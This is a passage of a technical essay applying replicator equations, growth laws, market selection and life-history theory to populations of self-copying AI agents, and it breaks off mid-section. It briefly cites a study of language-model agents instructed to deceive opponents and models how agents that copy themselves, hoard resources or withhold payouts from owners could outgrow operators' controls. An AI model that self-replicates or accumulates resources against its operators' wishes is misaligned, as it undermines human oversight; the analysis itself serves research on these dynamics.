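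Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no mutant strategy can invade a population in which everyone has adopted it. Novak, Chatterjee and Nowak (2013) give the formal definition in *Density games*. Write *P*(*S*, *T*) for the payoff to strategy *S* against strategy *T*. Then *E* is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every other strategy *S* either

*P*(*E*, *E*) > *P*(*S*, *E*), or *P*(*E*, *E*) = *P*(*S*, *E*) and *P*(*E*, *S*) > *P*(*S*, *S*).

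So a mutant must either do worse than the established strategy against established players, or do equally well against them and worse than the established strategy against mutants.

Hawk fails this test because a Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks get −3. Dove fails because a Hawk among Doves gets 4 while the Doves get 2. But attacking at random 40 per cent of the time passes. Every strategy earns 1.2 against it, so the tie-break applies. Against a mutant that attacks with probability *p*, the established strategy earns 5(0.4 − *p*)² more than a second such mutant would, which is positive for every *p* except 0.4.

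The same amount of fighting can therefore come from a population in which 40 per cent of agents are Hawks or from one in which every agent attacks 40 per cent of the time. An operator can stop the fighting in the first population, at least for a while, by deleting the Hawks, but the second has no separate group of attackers to delete.

Researchers have to measure the payoff matrix for real agents. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language-model agents write programs that could read an opponent's code before playing. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They then measured the average payoff for each pairing in two games. The deceivers didn't substantially outperform their opponents. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, and could rewrite their programs between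 rounds, so the payoffs are for the assigned goals rather than for fixed strategies.

### When types also differ outside the game

The Hawk–Dove calculation assumes that Hawks and Doves would grow equally fast if they never met anyone. Tarnita and Traulsen argue that this assumption often fails, and they start from equations that ecologists use for competing species, the Lotka–Volterra equations:

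d*nᵢ*/d*t* = *nᵢ*(*rᵢ* + Σ *aᵢⱼnⱼ*).

Here *rᵢ* is the growth rate of type *i* on its own, and *aᵢⱼ* is the effect that each agent of type *j* has on it. For two types, the shares follow

d*x*₁/d*t* = *N* *x*₁*x*₂[(*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*N* + *f*₁ − *f*₂],

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the average payoffs from the game. If *r*₁ equals *r*₂, the fraction vanishes and *N* affects only the speed. The fraction also fades away if the population grows without limit. In a limited population with unequal growth rates, however, *N* stays in the equation, and nobody can forecast the shares without also forecasting the total.

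The main example uses a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating, although a population of cooperators does better than a population of defectors. Cooperators get −3 from each other and −5 from defectors. Defectors get +1 from cooperators and −4 from each other. With equal growth rates, the cooperators die out. But if the cooperators' own growth rate is more than 25 per cent higher than the defectors', the two types coexist. With rates of 2 for cooperators and 1 for defectors, solving the equations gives a stable population with 37.5 per cent cooperators.

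Tarnita and Traulsen think this explains a puzzle about yeast. Some yeast cells make an enzyme that breaks table sugar into glucose, and 99 per cent of the benefit leaks to their neighbours. Researchers expected cells that didn't make the enzyme to take over, but in the laboratory both kinds survived together. An important reason is that the producers keep the other 1 per cent, which lets them grow much faster than non-producers when producers are rare and table sugar is the only food.

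### Splitting payoff into births and deaths

Argasinski and Broom (2012), in *Ecological theatre and the evolutionary game*, ask what units the "cost" of a fight comes in. If it means lost offspring, nobody can count them, because they never existed. They replace payoffs with births and deaths, which an observer can count. If type *i* has birth rate *bᵢ* and death rate *dᵢ*, then

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*[(*bᵢ* − b̄) − (*dᵢ* − d̄)],

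where b̄ and d̄ are population averages. This is still the replicator equation, since *rᵢ* = *bᵢ* − *dᵢ*. The split starts to matter when something affects births but not deaths.

Suppose operators copy one type of agent at a rate of 0.10 per day and never lose any. They copy a second type at 0.30 per day but lose it at 0.20. Both types grow at 0.10 per day, so the plain replicator equation predicts constant shares. Now suppose half of all attempted copies fail because no machine is free. The first type then grows at 0.05 per day, while the second shrinks at 0.05. If this continues, the second type falls from 50 per cent of the population to 1 per cent in about 46 days.

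If operators instead let every copy run and made room by deleting agents at random, both death rates would rise equally and the shares would stay constant. In *Instant cost and delayed reward*, a work in progress, Argasinski, Rudnicki and Szczelina (2026) make the same distinction for animals: crowding that kills adults can cancel out of the replicator equation, but crowding that kills newborns does not. They also find that a long enough delay before newborns mature can make an equilibrium unstable. Successors that need training have such a delay, unlike exact copies of an agent.

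Argasinski and Broom multiply births by 1 − *N*/*K*, where *K* is the number of places to live. It is as if each newborn tried one place at random and died if it was taken. In this model, selection stops once the places are full, unless some adults die and free them. Agents with no natural lifespan free places only if someone deletes them. If nobody does, the mixture of types stays as it was when the hardware filled up, even if one type would copy itself much faster given the space.

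Counting deaths also changes the Hawk–Dove game, because a Hawk that dies in a fight loses the offspring it would have had afterwards. Suppose the winner of a contest has *W* offspring, and each Hawk dies with probability *d* when two Hawks fight. Argasinski and Broom find that, with no crowding and no other births or deaths, the classical benefit equals *W* and the classical cost equals *d*(*W* + 2), so the cost rises with *W*. A stable mixture of Hawks and Doves requires the cost to exceed the benefit, which means *d* must be above 0.5 if winners have two offspring and above 0.8 if they have eight.

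With crowding, the result can depend on how full the habitat was at the start. In one simulation, winners have ten offspring, Hawks have a 50 per cent chance of dying when they fight each other, and there are 10,000 places. Hawks start at 5 per cent of the population. They take over if the initial population is 20, but settle at about a quarter if it is 9,763. When nearly every place is taken, most newborns die, so winners gain few surviving offspring, but fights are just as deadly. In the small population, newborns survive, and Hawks become dominant before the habitat fills up. Deaths from their fights then hold the population at about 7,800, which leaves enough free places for fighting to remain advantageous. The replicator equation with fixed payoffs would give the same result for both starting populations.

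In *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, Argasinski, Bedi and Broom (2026) reject the simplifying assumption that population size settles quickly while shares change slowly, because the same births and deaths drive both. They also describe populations that only appear to settle. In one Hawk–Dove example, the equilibrium disappears if the background death rate exceeds 0.125. At 0.126, some populations almost stop changing for a long time and then decline rapidly. An operator who saw steady numbers for a few weeks could easily mistake such a population for a stable one.

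### When payoff sets the limit to crowding

In the models above, payoff changes how fast a type grows. Novak and colleagues let it change how much crowding a type can tolerate:

d*nᵢ*/d*t* = *rᵢnᵢ*(1 − *N*/*Kᵢ*), with *Kᵢ* = Σ *aᵢⱼxⱼ*.

Type *i* grows while the total population is below *Kᵢ* and shrinks when it is above. The limit *Kᵢ* is the type's average payoff, so it depends on the mixture of types. The equilibria, except for the empty population, have the same shares as in the replicator equation. If there are two types with equal growth rates *rᵢ*, the equilibria also have the same stability as in the replicator equation.

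A slow-growing type can replace a much faster one. In one example, every limit is 10 except the fast type's limit among its own kind, which is 9.9. The fast type grows 50 times as fast as its rival when there is plenty of room, and it quickly fills the habitat, but the slow type then gradually replaces it.

This seems to contradict Tarnita and Traulsen's finding that faster growth could rescue a losing type, but in their equations faster growth also brings more tolerance of crowding, because a type living alone settles at a population proportional to its growth rate. Novak and colleagues treat growth rate and tolerance of crowding separately. An agent that needs fewer computing resources might both multiply faster and fit more copies on the same hardware, as in Tarnita and Traulsen's model. An agent that only has a faster copying routine is closer to the density game, and would lose its advantage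 once the hardware was full.

Density games can also turn a stable mixture into an endless cycle. Novak and colleagues use these limits, which one could read as thousands of agents:

| Limit for | Among type 1 | Among type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 9 |

The replicator equation predicts a stable mixture with 83 per cent type 1. The density game also predicts this if type 1's growth rate is 1 and type 2's is 2. But if type 2's growth rate is 5, the mixture becomes unstable and both populations rise and fall forever.

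When type 2 is common, both limits are high and the population is large. Type 1 has the slightly higher limit, so its share grows. But its spread lowers both limits far below the current population, and both types shrink. Type 2 shrinks faster because its higher growth rate also multiplies its losses. Eventually the population is small and mostly type 1. Type 2 now has the higher limit and recovers quickly, and the cycle starts again. A modeller who measured shares only once could therefore conclude that either type was winning, depending on when they measured.

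### What the equation covers and what it leaves out

The replicator equation runs in continuous time, so it already allows copying at any moment. It doesn't need a fixed lifespan either. A constant hazard of deletion lowers the growth rate, and an agent that nobody ever deletes has a hazard of zero. However, the basic equation ignores differences of age and size within a type, although theorists have built age-structured versions.

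The equation can't introduce new types, because a type with a share of zero keeps a share of zero. But in the experiments by Pilgrim and colleagues, almost every replacement had a new prompt, and the 30 runs produced 1,751 of them. Rewording the prompts may also have changed the agents' behaviour without selection. In a neutral version of the experiment, where success had no effect on survival, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the researchers couldn't rule out a bias in the rewording.

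The neutral version also shows how much chance matters in a small population. In each round the researchers removed two of the 20 agents at random and replaced them with offspring of randomly chosen parents. All 20 founding lineages had the same prospects, so the replicator equation would keep each at 5 per cent. After 25 rounds only 6.7 lineages remained on average, and the largest held 32 per cent of the population. In the market that charged for tokens, the largest held 93 per cent. Chance alone could explain why one lineage holds a third of a small population, but it is a much less plausible explanation for 93 per cent.

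How much chance matters depends partly on the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes the replicator equation run ten times faster but doesn't change the outcome. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) explains that in a finite population, larger payoffs also strengthen selection relative to chance. Four standard strategies coexist almost as if selection were absent when the stakes are very small, but agents that always defect take over almost completely when the stakes are large. Models with chance can also let the population size vary, as *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks* (2025) does.

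Finally, the derivation assumes that shares change only through births and deaths. If 200 Doves download a Hawk's instructions, the Hawks' share rises even though no agent has reproduced or died. We may not be able to distinguish switching from births and deaths using the shares alone, because we can also derive the replicator equation from agents that imitate more successful ones.

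## Growth: when an agent gains resources instead of making copies

The replicator equation above is based on the number of agents, so it leaves out growth without copying. As with the Price equation, a modeller can fix this by counting machines instead, or whatever resource the agents compete for. In this section, fitness means the rate at which an agent or type gains resources, per unit it already holds.

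Suppose each agent of type *i* gains machines in proportion to its size, at a rate *gᵢ* per day. The type's total then also grows at the rate *gᵢ*, however its agents divide the machines among themselves. The earlier derivation works unchanged with machines in place of agents, and the type's share *yᵢ* of all machines follows

d*yᵢ*/d*t* = *yᵢ*(*gᵢ* − ḡ).

Growing and copying are equivalent here. Suppose one type starts as a single agent with one machine, and the number of such agents doubles every ten days. Another type also starts as a single agent with one machine, but it doubles its machines every ten days instead of copying itself. After 100 days each type has 1,024 machines, half the total. But the second type makes up only 0.1 per cent of the agents, so anyone who counted agents would think it was nearly extinct.

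Biologists have also counted resources. Van Valen, in *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy*, lists "differential expansion" alongside premature death and extinction as results of competition. Growing and copying can still carry different risks, since losing one large agent means losing all its machines at once. The later discussion of death and shared failure covers this difference.

### Three growth laws

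Growth needn't be proportional to size. A type with twice the machines may gain less than twice as much, because it has already taken the best-paid work. It may also gain more than twice as much, if large buyers get discounts. A simple law covers all these cases:

d*X*/d*t* = *kX*^*p*.

Here *X* is the type's total resources, *k* is its efficiency and *p* describes its returns to size. Growth per machine is *kX*^(*p*−1), which falls as the type gets bigger if *p* is below 1, stays constant if *p* is 1, and rises if *p* is above 1.

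Now let two types compete for a fixed total, which we can set to 1 so that *X* is also a share. To keep the total constant, every type loses machines at the same rate φ:

d*Xᵢ*/d*t* = *kᵢXᵢ*^*p* − φ*Xᵢ*, with φ = Σ *kⱼXⱼ*^*p*.

Since φ is the same for both types, the one with the higher growth per machine gains share. The table compares a fast type with *k* = 2 and a slow type with *k* = 1.

| *p* | Growth per machine when the fast type has 20% (fast, slow) | Growth per machine when the fast type has 90% (fast, slow) | Outcome |
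|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4.5, 1.1 | 2.1, 3.2 | Lasting shares of 80% and 20% |
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | The fast type takes over |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8 | 1.8, 0.1 | The fast type wins only if it starts above one third |

With *p* = 1/2, the two types grow equally fast when 2/√*X*₁ = 1/√*X*₂, so *X*₁ is four times *X*₂ and the shares are 80 and 20 per cent. If the fast type has more than 80 per cent, it loses share until it returns to 80. With *p* = 2, growth per machine is equal when 2*X*₁ = *X*₂, so the fast type has a one-third share. This balance is unstable, and a fast type that starts with 30 per cent loses everything to a rival half as efficient.

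These laws come from research on the origin of life. In *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, Karev and Koonin (2013) credit the general equation to Szathmáry and Maynard Smith and give the usual names for its outcomes. Sub-exponential growth (*p* below 1) leads to "survival of everybody", exponential growth (*p* = 1) to survival of the fittest, and super-exponential growth (*p* above 1) to "survival of the common". Growth is called parabolic when *p* = 1/2 and hyperbolic when *p* = 2.

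Most self-copying molecules that chemists have made grow parabolically. They are short genetic strands, and a new copy tends to stick to the strand it came from, which stops both from being copied again. *From Replicators to Reproducers* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1997) argues that the earliest such molecules therefore survived as a varied population instead of giving way to a single type. Hyperbolic growth can arise when it takes two molecules to make a third.

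The 80–20 split also arises without competition. Karev and Koonin show that if every type grows with no limit on the total, each type's long-run share is proportional to *k*^(1/(1−*p*)). For *p* = 1/2 this is *k*², so a type that is twice as efficient as another ends up four times as large. The types can coexist in very unequal shares if *p* is close to 1. With *p* = 0.9, the exponent is 10 and the more efficient type ends up 1,024 times as large as the other.

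Hyperbolic growth without a limit would reach infinity in a finite time. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, give this time as 1/(*kX*₀), where *X*₀ is the starting amount. The type with the larger *kX*₀ reaches infinity first, so a fast type with *k* = 2 again needs to start with more than a third of the total. Real agents would run out of hardware long before then, but a type with increasing returns could still become dominant because it started early, so its success would be poor evidence that it was more efficient. *The monetary growth order* (2012) makes a similar point about increasing returns in economies.

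The exponent *p* can also depend on conditions such as crowding. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two kinds of molecule that copied each other on a grid. When copying was slow, their numbers grew super-exponentially. When it was fast, the molecules formed a crowded cluster that could add new members only at its edge. In two dimensions, the length of a cluster's edge is proportional to the square root of its area, so growth became parabolic. A value of *p* measured while an agent has room to grow may therefore be wrong once its surroundings fill up.

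### When competitors follow different laws

Sakref and Rivoire (2023), in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, found that a sub-exponential type can beat an exponential one, although one might expect the exponential type to win eventually. Their model is a tank that receives food at a constant rate and loses some of its contents at the same rate. An exponential type can grow only if the concentration of food in the tank is above a certain threshold, and a sub-exponential type can push the concentration below that threshold.

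For example, suppose the exponential type has an efficiency of 1 and the parabolic type an efficiency of 2, both relative to the rate at which the tank drains. The exponential type then needs a food concentration above 1. If the incoming food has a concentration of 3, the exponential type can survive in the tank on its own. But the parabolic type would reduce the concentration to 0.75, which is too low for the exponential type to survive.

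With richer food, both survive. At an incoming concentration of 10, the exponential type settles at 5 units and the parabolic type at 4, while at 100 the exponential type has 95 and the parabolic type still has 4. An operator who tested two such types on a small budget could choose the parabolic one as the winner, then find that the other took nearly all the extra resources when the budget grew.

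When *p* is below 1, however, a sub-exponential type can never die out in this model, which is unrealistic. This happens because its growth per unit becomes infinite as its abundance approaches zero. In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) avoid this by modelling how strands pair up. Strands of a rare type seldom meet, so the type grows exponentially at first and slows only when it becomes common. Each type therefore has a maximum growth rate and can join an established community only if this rate exceeds the community's current growth rate.

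This limits "survival of everybody". In one community of ten types, Kovács and colleagues changed one type so that its single strands no longer paired up, which made its growth exponential. It then excluded the four types with lower maximum growth rates, and any increase in the total amount of replicators went to it alone. The remaining sub-exponential types were so scarce that they could later die out by chance. Digital agents don't form pairs of strands, but a nearly extinct type of agent won't grow infinitely fast either. The 80–20 result is therefore more reliable for two established types than for a newcomer with one machine.

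### Should an agent grow or copy itself?

The growth laws above apply to a type's total resources. If returns instead depend on each agent's size, an agent can change its lineage's growth rate by dividing.

Suppose an agent with *x* machines gains √*x* − 1 machines per day. The square root could reflect the difficulty of coordinating more machines, and the 1 is a fixed running cost. Growth per machine is then

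1/√*x* − 1/*x*.

The derivative of growth per machine is zero when √*x* = 2, so the rate peaks at 0.25 per day when *x* = 4. An agent with one machine only covers its costs and doesn't grow. The rate is 0.19 with 16 machines and 0.09 with 100.

A lineage can't keep every agent at exactly four machines, because agents need to grow before they divide. If each agent splits into two equal halves and copying is free, the best time to split is when the two halves would together gain as much as the whole:

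√*x* − 1 = 2(√(*x*/2) − 1).

The solution is about 5.8 machines. Splitting earlier or later than this slows the lineage's growth. When agents split at this size, the lineage grows at an average rate of about 0.248 per day, close to the peak of 0.25.

If an agent starts with three machines and splits whenever it reaches six, and its descendants do the same, the lineage doubles every 2.8 days. After 28 days, it has 1,024 agents and 3,072 machines. An agent that started with three machines but never split would have about 168 machines.

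Splitting too early is worse than not splitting at all. An agent that divides when it has two machines leaves two agents with one machine each, and neither will ever grow. Waiting is also better when copying uses up machines. If each split uses up one, the best plan is to grow to nine machines and divide into two agents with four each, and the lineage then doubles every 3.4 days.

Copying only helps if it removes the cause of the diminishing returns. If returns diminish because large agents are hard to coordinate, one agent with 100 machines gains 9 machines a day, while 25 agents with four each gain 25 between them. But if returns diminish because customers want only a limited amount of this type's work, the 25 agents still earn only 10 machines a day between them. Each also pays the fixed cost of one machine a day, so together they lose 15 a day.

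This affects which growth law applies to the type. If coordination problems slow growth, each agent grows sub-exponentially, but a lineage that keeps dividing grows exponentially. Two such lineages won't settle at 80 and 20 per cent, because the faster one will take over. If limited demand slows growth, the type grows sub-exponentially however many copies it makes.

With increasing returns, agents gain more by merging than by splitting. Suppose an agent with *x* machines gains *x*²/100 per day. Two agents with ten machines each would together gain two machines a day, but if they merged, the resulting agent would gain four. The largest agent also grows fastest per machine, so an early lead tends to increase.

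The same agents may do best to merge when small and split when large. Under the √*x* − 1 rule, two agents with 1.5 machines each gain a total of 0.45 per day, but would gain 0.73 if they merged. A population will usually contain agents of many sizes, and a later section on combining size, storage, copying and switching gives a model for that case.

### Market selection and the Kelly rule

Economists have a detailed theory of selection among agents that grow without reproducing. The agents are investors, and each one's share of total wealth takes the place of population share. According to the market selection hypothesis, investors with accurate beliefs gradually take wealth from the others until prices reflect those beliefs.

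The theory starts with growth under risk. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a bet on the correct side returns double the stake. Staking everything on heads each round maximises an agent's expected wealth, which grows by 20 per cent a round. But the agent loses everything the first time the coin lands tails, and it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds.

In 1956, John Larry Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, described a better rule for long-run growth. The Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Gains and losses multiply from round to round, so their logarithms add, and over many rounds the average logarithm per round settles near its expected value. In the coin example, an agent can follow the rule by staking 60 per cent of its wealth on heads and 40 per cent on tails. Its wealth then rises by a fifth after heads and falls by a fifth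 after tails, which gives long-run growth of about 2 per cent a round. The stakes match the probabilities, as in the bet-hedging lineages described earlier, but here a single agent is dividing its wealth between the outcomes, rather than a lineage dividing its members.

In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) let investors who follow this rule trade with one another. In the simplest case, one asset pays out after heads and another after tails. Investor *i* puts a fraction *bᵢ* of its investment into the heads asset, where *bᵢ* is the probability it assigns to heads. The price of that asset is the average of these fractions, weighted by wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and the coin lands heads, investor *i*'s share of wealth changes from *rᵢ* to

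*rᵢ*′ = *rᵢbᵢ* / Σ *rⱼbⱼ*.

This is a discrete-time form of the replicator equation, with the fraction invested in the winning asset as fitness. It is also Bayes' rule for updating the probabilities of competing hypotheses, which is why Blume and Easley call the market a Bayesian learner. But market prices can't end up more accurate than the beliefs of the best-informed investor. If nobody knows the true probability, the investor whose beliefs are closest to it ends up with almost all the wealth, and prices remain wrong.

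Relative entropy measures how fast an investor with wrong beliefs falls behind. If the true probability of outcome *s* is *qₛ*, and investor *i* believes it is *bᵢₛ*, then

*Iᵢ* = Σ *qₛ* ln(*qₛ*/*bᵢₛ*).

An investor who thinks heads has an 80 per cent chance has a relative entropy of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.105. An investor with the right beliefs and the same saving rate typically doubles its wealth relative to the first investor about every seven rounds.

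### Saving can matter more than accuracy

Investors also spend some of their wealth. Let βᵢ be investor *i*'s discount factor, which measures patience. In the simplest version of the model it is also the fraction of wealth that the investor saves each round. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

*sᵢ* = ln βᵢ − *Iᵢ*.

Any investor whose index is below the market's highest will eventually have almost nothing. The index omits attitudes to risk because, under the model's assumptions, they don't affect who survives.

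Suppose an investor with correct beliefs saves 80 per cent of its wealth each round, and another, which wrongly believes that heads has an 80 per cent chance, saves 95 per cent. Their indices are −0.223 and −0.156, so the investor with the wrong beliefs wins, and the market comes to price heads as if its probability were 80 per cent. *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules* also finds that an investor's share rises if it both invests more than the market average and earns an above-average payoff.

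Any profit a digital agent pays to its owner counts as spending. An agent that reinvests everything could outgrow a better-informed one that pays out a large part of its wealth. Selection on resources would then favour agents that keep what they earn, even if owners would prefer the ones that pay out.

### Where market selection fails

The survival index applies to complete markets, in which investors can bet separately on every possible outcome. It also requires total wealth to stay bounded, or at least not to grow too quickly. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2011) largely confirmed the market selection hypothesis for complete markets with very different kinds of investors.

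The hypothesis can fail in incomplete markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that attitudes to risk can then affect who survives. In one of their examples, an overly optimistic investor saves too much and comes to dominate. Digital agents may well face incomplete markets, for example if they can't insure themselves against a new regulation or their own deletion.

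New arrivals can also upset the result. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models investors who have finite lives, with new ones continually entering. The investors who set prices are rich because they were right in the past, and those with better current beliefs often die before profiting from those beliefs. Agents without a natural lifespan would have longer to benefit from being right, but an operator who regularly replaced them would bring the problem back.

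Having the highest survival index doesn't guarantee a stable share either. Suppose a coin is fair, and of two equally patient investors, one believes the chance of heads is 40 per cent and the other believes it is 60 per cent. They are equally wrong, so neither has an advantage. But chance will sometimes give one of them nearly all the wealth and sometimes the other, and prices will swing between the two beliefs. If there are more than three possible outcomes, Blume and Easley find that an investor whose beliefs lie between those of the others can vanish despite having the joint-highest index.

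Investors who learn need a different measure, and *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) uses regret, which is how far the logarithm of an investor's wealth falls short of what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have achieved. Given two investors' starting amounts, the difference between their regrets determines the ratio of their wealth. An investor therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount.

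This standard is stricter than the usual one in computer science, which counts a learning method as successful if its regret grows only with the logarithm of time. If one investor's regret after *T* rounds is ln *T* and its rival's stays constant, the first investor's wealth relative to the rival's falls in proportion to 1/*T*, reaching about a thousandth of its original level after 1,000 rounds. That decline is slow compared with the effect of a fixed error. An investor who always bet on an 80 per cent chance of heads would typically fall that far behind a correct one in about 66 rounds.

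Easley and colleagues show that a Bayesian investor can be such a rival if the true model is among a finite number it considers. If the true model is missing, its regret grows in proportion to time, and investors with slower-growing regret drive it out. Small random errors in how it updates its beliefs can have the same effect. They therefore propose a hybrid that follows the Bayesian strategy but switches to a more robust learning method if the Bayesian one falls too far behind.

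All these results assume that investors ignore their own effect on prices. An agent that owned half of all the hardware could profit by deliberately moving prices, so its growth would depend on its market power as well as its beliefs and savings.

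## Reproducing at any age: why timing changes which type wins

An agent can copy itself early or late, and the timing can matter more than the number of copies. Lifetime output, *R*₀, is the expected number of copies an agent makes before it disappears, however long that takes. The growth rate, *r*, is the exponential rate at which the type multiplies per day, so it gives early copies more weight. These two measures of fitness can rank the same pair of types in opposite orders, and which ranking predicts the winner depends on what stops the population from growing.

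### The Euler–Lotka equation

Let *B*(*t*) be the number of copies that a type makes per day at time *t*. Agents that are now *a* days old started at time *t* − *a*, when the type was making *B*(*t* − *a*) copies per day. A fraction *l*(*a*) of them are still running, and each makes copies at a rate *m*(*a*) at that age. Adding up over all ages gives

*B*(*t*) = ∫ *B*(*t* − *a*) *l*(*a*) *m*(*a*) d*a*.

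If the type grows exponentially at rate *r*, then *B*(*t* − *a*) equals *B*(*t*) times e^(−*ra*). Dividing both sides by *B*(*t*) leaves the Euler–Lotka equation:

1 = ∫ e^(−*ra*) *l*(*a*) *m*(*a*) d*a*.

The sum that gave the daily growth factor λ in Godfrey-Smith's example is the same equation for whole days, with λ = e^*r*.

The factor e^(−*ra*) works like a discount rate in finance. In a population that doubles every day, a copy made tomorrow is worth half as much as a copy made today, because by tomorrow it will be part of a population twice the size. Without the discount, the integral is simply lifetime output:

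*R*₀ = ∫ *l*(*a*) *m*(*a*) d*a*.

The right-hand side of the Euler–Lotka equation falls as *r* rises, so only one value of *r* satisfies it. That value is positive if *R*₀ is above 1 and negative if *R*₀ is below 1. Either measure can therefore always be used to tell whether a type is growing, as Diekmann (2004) points out in *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*. But the type with the higher *R*₀ does not always have the higher growth rate, *r*.

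### Two early copies or ten late ones

Suppose an early agent makes two copies when it is one day old, and a late agent makes ten when it is five days old. Each survives until it copies, then shuts down. For the early type, the Euler–Lotka equation is 2e^(−*r*) = 1, so *r* = ln 2, or 0.69 per day. For the late type, it is 10e^(−5*r*) = 1, so *r* = ln 10 / 5, or 0.46 per day.

After ten days, one early agent has become 1,024 agents and one late agent has become 100. The late type stays the same size for five days and then multiplies by ten, so its *r* is an average. To keep up with the early type, it would have to make 32 copies on day five, because the early type doubles five times while the late agent waits.

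### How crowding changes the ranking

The early type would pass a million agents in 20 days, so something will soon limit it. Suppose operators make room by deleting agents at random. As before, this lowers both growth rates equally, even though the types copy at different ages. A deletion rate of δ per day multiplies the chance of reaching age *a* by e^(−δ*a*). Multiplying this by the discount e^(−*r**a*) gives e^(−(*r*+δ)*a*), so each type's new growth rate *r* is its old rate minus δ. The early type keeps its growth-rate lead of 0.23 per day.

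Suppose operators delete nothing but refuse some requests to copy, so that only a fraction *q* of attempted copies succeed. The growth rates become ln(2*q*) for the early type and ln(10*q*)/5 for the late one. The early type grows faster only if more than about 75 per cent of attempts succeed. When half of all attempts fail, the early type stops growing, but the late type still grows at 0.32 per day. The late type continues to fill the hardware as long as more than one attempt in ten succeeds.

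The table shows both types in an empty data centre and then under the conditions in which each winner stops growing.

| Conditions | Early type: *r* per day, copies per lifetime | Late type: *r* per day, copies per lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of room | 0.69, 2 | 0.46, 10 |
| Random deletion at a hazard of 0.69 per day | 0, 1 | −0.23, 0.31 |
| One copy attempt in ten succeeds | −1.61, 0.2 | 0, 1 |

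Whether an operator deletes agents or refuses copies can therefore decide which type takes over. A trial run in a half-empty data centre would be a poor guide to the effect of refusing copies, because the type that reproduces early leads until the hardware begins to fill.

*On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific* (Mylius and Diekmann, 1995) gives the general result. For populations of steady size in which everyone has the same life history, it identifies three conditions under which the life history that no rare alternative can invade also maximises some simple quantity. Depending on how crowding acts, that quantity may be lifetime output, the growth rate or something else, so choosing the right measure of fitness requires first specifying how crowding limits the population.

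Selection can maximise lifetime output even though agents in a population of steady size leave one copy each on average, because the two outputs are measured in different environments. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) makes this explicit by always writing fitness as a function of both the type and its environment. Selection maximises *R*₀ in an empty environment, where it is 10 for the late type. The winner then fills the environment until its actual output falls to 1.

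They also show that if conditions vary along a single scale from good to bad, the type that can survive the worst conditions wins. The early type tolerates a hazard of up to 0.69 per day and the late type only 0.46, so the early type wins when crowding kills agents. The late type can persist when only one copy in ten succeeds, while the early type needs one in two, so the late type wins when crowding blocks copying. If conditions can't be ranked on a single scale, selection need not maximise anything.

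Diekmann considers plants that reproduce once, after either one year or two, and then die. Suppose a one-year-old plant has four offspring and a two-year-old has ten, and a plant has at most an 80 per cent chance of surviving a winter. If crowding kills only newborns, waiting gives an average of eight offspring instead of four, so the two-year plants win. If crowding makes every winter equally dangerous for young and old, the one-year plants win, because their four offspring a year exceed the two-year plants' yearly equivalent, which is the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

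He also considers plants that compete only with others of their own age. Crowding then has two measures, one for each age, and he calls the idea of a fitness measure "simply nonsense" in such cases. The digital equivalent might be a data centre where new copies compete for small machines while agents waiting to reach day five compete for large ones. Both types could then persist, with half of all copies finding a small machine and one in five of the waiting agents getting a large one. Each type would leave one copy per agent, and any increase in late agents would make large machines scarcer, which would bring the number of late agents back down.

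### Copying from birth

An exact copy of an agent has its parent's abilities at once, so it may be able to copy itself from its first moment. Suppose an agent makes copies at a constant rate *b* and faces a constant hazard μ. The Euler–Lotka equation becomes

1 = ∫ *b* e^(−(*r*+μ)*a*) d*a* = *b*/(*r* + μ),

so *r* = *b* − μ. With one copy a day and a hazard of 0.1 per day, *r* is 0.9. Lifetime output is *b*/μ, or 10.

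If each new agent has to wait *T* days before it can copy, the integral starts at *T* instead of zero, and the equation becomes

*r* + μ = *b* e^(−(*r*+μ)*T*).

This has no solution in ordinary algebra, but a computer can find *r* easily.

| Wait before first copying | *r* per day | Doubling time | Lifetime output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.8 days | 10 |
| 1 day | 0.47 | 1.5 days | 9.0 |
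| 5 days | 0.17 | 4.2 days | 6.1 |
| 10 days | 0.07 | 9.3 days | 3.7 |

A one-day wait before copying lowers lifetime output by a tenth but nearly halves the growth rate, because the delay affects every generation and generations are short in this population. Removing the deletion hazard completely would raise the growth rate of an agent with no wait only from 0.9 to 1 per day. An agent that is never deleted but must wait a day grows at 0.57 per day, well below the 0.9 of an agent that starts copying at once and has a 10 per cent daily hazard.

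The advantage of a quick start mostly disappears if crowding blocks copying. Suppose the one-day type has filled the hardware, so that only about 11 per cent of copy attempts succeed. A rare type with no wait would then grow at about 0.01 per day and slowly take over. If operators instead held the one-day type steady by deleting agents at random, the no-wait type would grow at 0.43 per day.

Lifetime output can't rank agents that have no hazard. If they copy at a constant rate forever, their expected output is infinite, whether they make one copy an hour or one a year.

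### Delays that act like a juvenile period

Digital agents don't need to grow up, but other things can stop a new copy from making copies of its own:

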